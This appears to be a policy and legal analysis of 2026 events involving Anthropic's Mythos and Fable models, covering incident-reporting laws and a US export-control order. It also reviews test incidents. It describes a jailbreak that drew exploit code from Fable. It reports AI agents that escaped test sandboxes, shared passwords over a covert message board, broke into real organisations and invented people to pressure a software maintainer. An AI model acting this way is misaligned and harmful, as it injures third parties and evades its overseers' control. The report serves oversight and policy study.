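- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques" to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

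The April access meets none of these. Nobody died or was injured, so it would not qualify even if using a model counted as "access" to its weights. A lawyer might argue that it does, because the server needs the weights to compute each answer, but that stretches the words a long way, since the user never sees the weights. There was also no catastrophic harm, and the people using the model, not the model itself, concealed what they were doing.

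The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the law further, because it covers only risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices doesn't count towards the billion, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack that a criminal planned with Mythos Preview and then directed at each stage would arguably fall outside that wording, however large the damage. The table applies the definition to worse versions of the April case.

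| What happens | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Outsiders use the model through an interface and harm nobody | No |
| Outsiders steal the weights and harm nobody | No, because the first category requires death or injury |
| Outsiders steal the weights and use them in an attack that injures someone | Yes |
| Outsiders use the interface to direct an attack on a hospital, and one patient dies | Probably not, unless "loss of control" includes control over access |
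| Outsiders direct every stage of an attack that causes $2 billion in property damage | Probably not, because people supervised the model |
| The model carries out the same attack without supervision | Yes |

The second row may be the most surprising. As the Act is worded, if a thief copied the weights of even the most dangerous model, the developer would not have to tell California until somebody was hurt.

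When an incident does qualify, the developer has 15 days from discovering it to inform the state's Office of Emergency Services. If Anthropic learned of the access on 21 April, the deadline would have been 6 May. The deadline falls to 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but not if an intrusion only threatens to become such an incident.

Anthropic may have reported the incident to California voluntarily. The Act exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so such a report would not necessarily have become public. The first official summary of reports is due in 2027, and the office must remove anything that identifies the companies.

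A developer might also break SB 53 by ignoring its own published safety framework, which the Act requires large developers to follow. But the only security practices a framework must describe are those that protect "unreleased model weights" from being changed or transferred. The Act has no express requirements about who may send requests to a model.

**New York.** The RAISE Act did not apply in April because it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the state's official code (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The answer would have been the same if it had applied, because the amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, uses the same four categories as California in almost the same words, including "results in death or bodily injury".

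Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The compromise adopted much of the Californian text. The bill that legislators had passed in June 2025 was broader. It counted unauthorised use of a frontier model as a safety incident if the use gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under that wording, it would have been an open question whether the outsiders' use of Mythos was a safety incident, though Anthropic could have argued that building websites was very weak evidence of such a risk.

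New York did keep a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Pozza, Scott and White single out as a marked departure from California in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to form "a reasonable belief" that one has. The second trigger is useful because a company could not delay its report simply by keeping an investigation open. Failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

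Illinois's SB 315 wasn't yet law when the group gained access. The governor signed it in July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that SB 315 shares much of its structure with other laws but is stricter in requiring outside evaluation. The paper also finds that all current US state bills define catastrophic risk by high thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths or casualties and over $1 billion in damage. A reporting duty tied to thresholds like these would not cover harmless use through an interface, so SB 315 probably wouldn't have required a report either.

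The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, although the European Commission could not fine their developers until August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This list is wider than any of the American ones and has no billion-dollar threshold. It still requires harm, so on the known facts the Act itself would not have required a report.

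The EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act, comes closer. CSIS notes that its reporting deadlines depend on severity, from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code gives the theft of weights as one example of such a breach, and two weeks of unapproved use of a model that its developer considers too dangerous to release could plausibly be another. If so, counting five days from 21 April, the report would have been due on 26 April. However, the code uses the Act's definition of "serious incident", which requires harm. There is also some doubt about whether a model offered to about 50 chosen organisations was on the European market. Anthropic probably had no clear duty to report, but a cautious company would have done so.

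So nothing in these laws clearly obliged Anthropic to tell anyone. One reason for drawing the line where legislators did is that people often share passwords and resell accounts, so a duty to report every unauthorised use of every model would overwhelm a small state office with trivial cases. CSIS observes that the more demanding state bills failed while those closer to existing industry practice passed. Of the nine frameworks CSIS compared, only Anthropic's own proposal for a transparency law, published while states were debating these bills, contained no security measures.

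But the narrow definition fits poorly with the purpose stated at the start of California's SB 53, which is that reports should keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A leak of a restricted model is such a risk, and the authorities can do the most about it before anyone is hurt. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, takes a broader view in its public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry, *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Surround Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), records the case because misuse could lead to severe harm, even though none had happened yet. However, the monitor relies on news coverage, so it can only record leaks that are already public.

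California may not revisit the question soon. By 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the Act's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but this requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. New York's new office can recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act, but its first report is not due until 2028.

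## Why did the US government block Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and was it lawful?

In June 2026 the US government used export-control law to stop foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. Officials acted after Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious that was, and Amazon's report does not appear to be public. The order lasted 18 days and ended before any court ruled on it. The government's broadest claim, that a foreigner who merely uses a model receives an export, was probably wrong in law.

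### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. It had tested Fable's safeguards with the US government beforehand, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

On the Thursday, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly warned senior officials about Fable. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, writes that Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that the model should have withheld. Amazon may not have run these tests on its own initiative, because an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and belongs to Project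 Glasswing, so its warning is hard to dismiss as an attack by a rival.

Officials then held several calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argued that the bypass was narrow. One official said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the models, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary.

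Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order took effect immediately and covered everyone except US citizens and permanent residents, so it applied to some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off Americans too.

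*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that switching the models off may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but the practical reason is credible, because Anthropic would have had to sort an enormous number of customers by nationality within hours, and each mistake could have been an offence.

Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the evidence and the legal basis for the order. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether the department had judged all developers' models by the same standard, and requested answers by 26 June.

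On that day Lutnick lifted part of the order. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, or to foreign employees of those organisations or of Anthropic itself, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This restored access for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

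Fable stayed offline, although it is the version with the stronger safeguards. Anyone could sign up for Fable, whereas the government had approved each organisation that would get Mythos. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version in a post on X on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks describing the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

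The public evidence for this is thin, consisting mainly of Sacks's post and remarks by unnamed officials. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that this was the job of CAISI, the testing body in the same department.

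Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the bypass in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the evening of the order. The company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said the flaws found were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

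Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gave a fuller account. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The exploit code makes the finding more serious than a request to fix flaws, and the first statement had left it out. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

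This is better evidence than anything the government has published, because anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. It shows that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new. But weak and strong models will perform alike on a test that is easy enough, so the comparison doesn't show what the same technique would have got out of Fable on harder code, with flaws that only a Mythos-class model could find.

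Anthropic's answer depends on how its classifiers work. They block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, which Anthropic made unusually wide for Fable. A jailbreak that unlocks only requests in this margin does little damage. Anthropic puts Amazon's technique in this category. That seems slightly generous, since the technique found vulnerabilities, and Anthropic itself gives looking for vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request.

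The best test would be to try the technique and variations on it against harder targets. CAISI may have done something like this. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the body that Kessler named as the source of the government's assessments thought highly of the safeguards that the government had just treated as inadequate. However, this is Anthropic's account, and safeguards that are strong overall can still have one bad gap.

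The two accounts of whether Anthropic refused to act are closer than they seem. Anthropic did not deny in either of its statements that officials asked it to withdraw Fable, and its argument that the jailbreak was minor explains why it would have refused. The timing is harder to establish. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull the models and had not been told earlier of a national security threat. White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking for cooperation. These accounts could both be true if the 90 minutes came after hours of calls about the jailbreak.

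An official gave Axios another reason for the order, saying the models should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic had made the same "head start" argument for Project Glasswing in April. By that reasoning, fixing the jailbreak might not have been enough to get the order lifted.

### China, South Korea and the Pentagon

The most serious explanation has the least evidence. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, quotes one unnamed person as saying that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The Semafor article does not say which group this was, how it got in or how the White House found out. Anthropic told Semafor that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and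 the export controls.

In a later summary, Nolan wrote that the group had used Amazon's jailbreak, but Semafor's source described access to Mythos. A group with access to Mythos would not have needed to jailbreak Fable. That would have been unauthorised access, as in April, but by a far more dangerous user.

Lutnick's letter did mention the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. This fits the Semafor story, which so far rests on a single anonymous claim, but hardly confirms it, because the regulation Lutnick used requires a finding of such a risk. Officials may have had secret evidence they couldn't share, but saying nothing to Anthropic would have been odd, since its records were the most obvious place to look for the intruder.

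In the weeks before the order, officials grew worried about a South Korean telecommunications company that Anthropic had approved to use Mythos, and they considered export controls, according to Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*. Anthropic withdrew the company's access, and the administration held off. The government was therefore worried about foreign access before Amazon found anything, and a private request or warning seems to have been enough that time.

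Some observers suspected that the export order was revenge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". When the order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it in a post about having removed Anthropic from the Pentagon. Sacks denied any connection between the order and the dispute.

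Judges have disagreed about the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label for Anthropic. In August a federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September a divided appeals panel in Washington found that national security concerns justified the exclusion, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither ruling was about the export order, so they are at most indirect evidence of why Lutnick acted.

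The evidence is mixed on whether the government singled out Anthropic. An official told Axios that no other model on the market posed the same risk, because none exceeded Mythos's level. This is debatable, since UK AISI's tests in the spring had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to be about as capable as Mythos Preview. However, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) notes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Officials were therefore worried about more than Anthropic's models, although only Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties.

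Amazon's warning is the best-supported cause of the order, because both sides agree that it happened and that it came just before the letter. The bad relationship may explain why a disagreement over one jailbreak led to a worldwide shutdown within about a day.

### The terms of the settlement

Before Fable returned, Anthropic changed the model's safeguards by training a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker.

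The 99 per cent figure applies to one known technique and is little guide to the next, which someone will presumably design to avoid the new classifier. Anthropic also acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which may help explain why the company hadn't wanted to make such a change at short notice.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026):

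- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases
- to inform the government of malicious activity

Commerce kept the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, objects that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm had an interest in saying this, but the criticism seems fair, because "should circumstances change" could cover almost anything, including a change in the administration's opinion of Anthropic.

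In its own, more detailed announcement, Anthropic promised government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, share its threat reports before publishing them, provide computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

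These promises probably would not have covered the April access to Mythos Preview. The Discord group said it had only built simple websites, which would not normally count as "malicious activity", and it got in without a jailbreak. A cautious company would probably report a similar case now, but the published terms do not clearly require it.

The dispute also showed that developers and governments had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed a scoring system, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The system would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it.

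People could still disagree about how to score Amazon's technique. By Anthropic's account, it would score very low on added ability, since eight other models could do the same. It might score higher on effort, because the prompts seem to have been fairly simple. The two sides disputed how many kinds of attack it would have worked for, so a scoring system would have helped only if someone had tested this before the order went out.

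### The letter and its legal basis

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Kessler told the House committee that it doesn't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments either, although they review licence applications.

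The order therefore took an ordinary form, but its scope was new. Earlier letters typically dealt with particular buyers, whereas this one applied to every foreign national. Lutnick cited two legal provisions for it, and both have problems.

**15 C.F.R. § 744.22** lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk of "diversion" to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities give a factual basis for fearing diversion. But it finds no precedent for using the regulation to control access by every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

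The government could reply that an item sent to a harmless buyer may be diverted to a harmful one, and that the person behind an account in Toronto may be in Beijing. This risk could justify controls on customers well outside the listed countries. It is a much weaker reason for including Anthropic's own foreign engineers, whose identities the company knows.

**50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)**, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, directs the Commerce Secretary to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The provision expressly allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which describes Lutnick's letter almost exactly.

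However, the provision applies only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which requires several departments to identify the technology together, with a period for public comment. Kessler said that the June order had no interagency review and needed none. That may be true of "is informed" letters in general, but unless an earlier process had already identified models of this kind, Commerce seems to have skipped a step that this statute requires.

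The text allows a quick letter only after the identification, in place of the regulations that would otherwise follow. A government lawyer might answer that interim controls would be useless in an emergency if a slow consultation had to come first, which is sensible as policy but does not change the order the text requires. Under the same section, the Secretary must consider end users, end uses and lists of restricted countries when setting the level of control, which fits poorly with one rule for all foreigners.

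The statute also forbids the Secretary to use this power over anything described in 50 U.S.C. § 1702(b), which protects "informational materials". A control that relies on § 4817 is therefore subject to the same limit as sanctions law, although Harvard Law Review describes the export regulations as lacking that limit. An AI model's answers are arguably informational materials, and perhaps the model is too, but it would be strange if the protection covered a working cyberattack just because it is text.

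### Is answering a prompt an export?

Both provisions apply only to an export, a re-export or a transfer within a country. Under the regulations, exporting includes sending or taking an item out of the United States, and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. The second kind is called a deemed export because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country.

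The government's legal case is easiest to make for Anthropic's foreign engineers. Someone who works directly with the weights has access to the technology itself, so the deemed-export rule probably applies. Rozenshtein points out that restricting these engineers could backfire by shutting out some of the people needed to fix the safeguards. The first of Lutnick's June letters covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but the second exempted them.

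Ordinary users are a harder case because they receive the model's answers, not its weights. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat providing those answers as a release of the model's technology. When BIS revised its rules in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one either, because it does not reveal the technology.

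Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) similarly describes the order as extending laws on the transfer of technology to its "mere usage". The case for the government starts from the purpose of those laws. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of capability they exist to govern. This is a good argument that the weights are a controllable item, but it doesn't show that a user receives them.

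Cloud computing offers the closest comparison. BIS issued advisory opinions on remote use of software in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown, BIS's consistent position is that such use is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June. Congress seems to have understood the law the same way. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, and the bill was still pending when Lutnick sent the letter. This helps Anthropic's case but is not conclusive, because a bill can be meant to clarify a power that already exists.

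Cloud computing is a good analogy for access to Mythos but a poor one for the model's most dangerous answers. A foreign company that rents an accounting program gets back its own figures in an organised form, whereas a Mythos user may get a working exploit that they could not have written, which looks much more like receiving something of military value.

Commerce might also have argued that access to a model amounts to a release of its technology, because distillation, which trains another model on its answers, lets the technology leave the country gradually. Anthropic would find it awkward to deny that this can happen, because it has accused three Chinese laboratories of distillation.

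Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to object code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. A skilled person can, with a lot of effort, work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answer a release.

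The analogy is persuasive, and Anthropic's case is in one respect stronger, because a person with the object code has the whole program in some form, while a Fable user has only a few answers. But the exclusion applies to object code, and BIS could decide that large-scale copying of AI models deserves different treatment. Even then, the argument would support limiting the volume of requests or acting against accounts that appear to belong to a rival laboratory. It wouldn't support blocking a Canadian lawyer who asks for summaries of a few contracts, since that isn't distillation.

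Anthropic could perhaps have relied on an exemption for widely disseminated software, a plausible defence according to Harvard Law Review. This defence seems weaker than the argument about release, because Mythos was never open to the public and Anthropic would struggle to argue both that its users never receive the software and that it has disseminated the software widely.

### Could the answers themselves be controlled?

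Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests a way round this difficulty. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If equipment or software for cyberattacks is a controlled item, an answer that explains how to make or use it might itself count as technology. The government would not then need to prove that the user received any part of the model, because the user received the answer.

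The law would produce very different results depending on what exactly it controls. The table applies three possible readings to simple cases.

| Situation | Control on weights | Control on dangerous answers | Control on any access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Canadian engineer without US residence works on the weights at Anthropic | Licence needed | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| A lawyer in Toronto asks Fable to summarise a contract | No licence needed | No licence needed | Licence needed |
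| A user in Toronto jailbreaks Fable and gets a working exploit | No licence needed | Licence probably needed | Licence needed |
| An American in Ohio gets the same exploit | No licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |

The control on dangerous answers best matches the government's stated concern and would not restrict the contract lawyer, but it is not what Lutnick ordered. Harvard Law Review objects that his letter named the two models without mentioning individual answers or specifying which controlled items they might help someone build. It also objects that the dangerous answers did not exist yet, so a foreign user had only potential access to them, which BIS has said is not a release.

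Rozenshtein recognises that the theory would not automatically justify a ban on all foreign use. The government would have to argue that a complete ban was a necessary precaution because Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The legal question would then depend on the disputed facts about Amazon's jailbreak. The precaution was excessive if the jailbreak enabled only routine work that eight other models could do, but the order is easier to defend if it would have worked on much harder targets.

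As the last row of the table shows, export law does not cover an American criminal who gets the exploit from a server in Virginia and uses it against a hospital in Ohio. The order protected Americans from one another only because Anthropic could not apply it to foreigners alone.

The government could not easily have used other powers instead. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but they come from a different statute with its own protection for informational materials. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control based on technical thresholds, using a temporary category already in the export rules. Every developer would then at least have known what the government was worried about, although the control would not by itself have settled whether remote access is an export.

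Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" three days after the order, before the letter was public. The letter makes the order look weaker. A court might well have upheld controls on the weights, and perhaps a narrower order about attack code. To defend a ban on every use by every foreigner, the government would have had to overcome its own advisory opinions and probably the missing identification step. Judges often defer to the executive on national security, as the appeals panel did in the Pentagon case, so Anthropic could not have been sure of winning.

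### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, challenged the order in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the complaint, in which the company called Fable "integral to building and operating its platform".

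Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export-control statute and interfered with protected informational materials. Legion was in some ways a good challenger, because its losses came directly from the shutdown and it had no dispute with the Pentagon to distract from the legal question.

Legion dropped the suit after access to the models returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), which Legion's lawyers at Spencer Fane published on 31 July. No judge decided whether using a hosted model is an export, or whether Commerce had to identify the technology first.

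The next developer to receive such a letter will therefore know little more about its rights than Anthropic did. It will probably obey before challenging the order, even if its lawyers expect to win, because disobeying carries criminal penalties and a lawsuit could take longer than the order lasts. In July Kessler made the same threat fairly openly, telling the House committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict how far a model spreads.

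## How do security failures change regulators' trust in developers?

Regulators depend on AI developers for most of what they know about restricted models. The developer runs many of the tests, chooses the customers and keeps the records that would show whether something had gone wrong. An outside body such as UK AISI can repeat some of the tests, but it can't normally see who has logged in or read the developer's internal alerts.

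A regulator has to trust that a developer is competent enough to contain its models and notice when containment fails. The regulator also has to trust the developer to report what it finds candidly, even when the facts are embarrassing, and to withdraw a profitable model when the evidence calls for it.

The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April mainly damaged trust in Anthropic's competence, because outsiders used the model for two weeks before anyone stopped them. The dispute in June was about whether Anthropic was willing to act. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) quotes David Sacks saying that Anthropic "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

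The remedy depends on how a company handles its mistakes. Security standards may be enough if the company is honest about them. If it hides them, the regulator needs the power to read its records, and if the company won't act on its mistakes, someone outside it must be able to order it to.

### The July test incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves with software tools. Their task was to write exploits, but they searched for the answers online. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an unreleased research model did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

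The agents were supposed to have no open internet connection, but they could download software through an internal service called Artifactory. They exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to reach the internet. They also used it as a message board to share passwords and techniques. Between 11 and 13 July they gained administrator control of a group of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

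OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the agents but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after Artifactory crashed, staff found that agents had given themselves administrator rights. OpenAI blocked that route and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents got out by another route the next day.

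OpenAI's report says that the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand how significant the message board was in early July. If so, a regulator who had asked them whether agents were working together to escape might have received a sincere but wrong answer. A company's honesty doesn't help a regulator much if the information never reaches the people who speak for the company.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July, despite some disadvantage to itself. The decision on 27 June to continue looks worse, but the staff who made it may not have understood what they were seeing.

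OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that six of 141,006 test runs had led to break-ins at three organisations. The testing firm Irregular had supplied the exercises. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. They did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

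Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it identified the system as real.

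Anthropic later had to correct both the number of incidents and its explanation of them. Its search had missed some records, including records of a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. A much wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to problems with the models, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. Its researchers then replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks Mythos 5 was reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

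The correction suggests that Anthropic is being candid, because there is no indication that anyone outside the company had discovered the fourth incident. It also raises doubts about the company's testing. In June, Anthropic reported a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, but it now accepts that its audits before release gave no warning of anything this severe. Anthropic probably believed its June assessment, but it would still have misled a regulator who relied on it.

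| Incident | When it happened (2026) | When the tester found it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August or later | Collecting records for an outside review |
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | From April | 24 July | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | An internal alert, then comparing notes with Hugging Face |
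| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at UK AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | An alert about data leaving the system |

Hugging Face noticed its own break-in and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI made the connection. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the first three victims in its own incidents, and neither had noticed anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's incidents might still be unknown.

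### UK AISI loses control of a test

Governments could rely less on developers by testing models themselves, but a public body can lose control of a test too. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real harm but acknowledges that only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases.

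The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It had accepted this risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. A mistake in some of the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve unless the agent went beyond its limits. Nobody was monitoring the runs in real time. The alert came from a general security system, which detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

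The incident hurt UK AISI's reputation for competence, but the institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert and published its account a week later. The incident also weakens the argument that tests would be safe if governments ran them instead of companies. Testers have to switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do, so a law that requires more testing creates more opportunities for this kind of accident unless it also sets rules for the test environment.

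### Congress and the FTC ask for records

According to *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026), 22 House Democrats wrote to Anthropic and 29 wrote to OpenAI on 10 August. In the letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), the members asked 17 questions and requested that the company release its logs. They wanted to know how often in the past year Anthropic's models had acted outside their permitted environments, and whether the company had told any public authority.

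The members also questioned Anthropic's evidence. The company had inferred what its models believed from their written reasoning, although its own research had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. The members were right to question this, and Anthropic later conceded that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a follow-up letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" and complained that the company had released no logs and had not fully answered most of the questions. By Casar's account, the reply confirmed that the earliest of the three incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months. This account comes from a critic, and Anthropic had some reason for caution, because it had said publishing more transcripts could expose the organisations its models had attacked.

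Casar also asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been only three incidents. There had been at least four. Anthropic discovered the missing records in August, but it is unclear whether it knew about the fourth incident when it replied. Omitting the incident showed a lack of candour if Anthropic knew about it, or, again, a lack of competence if it didn't.

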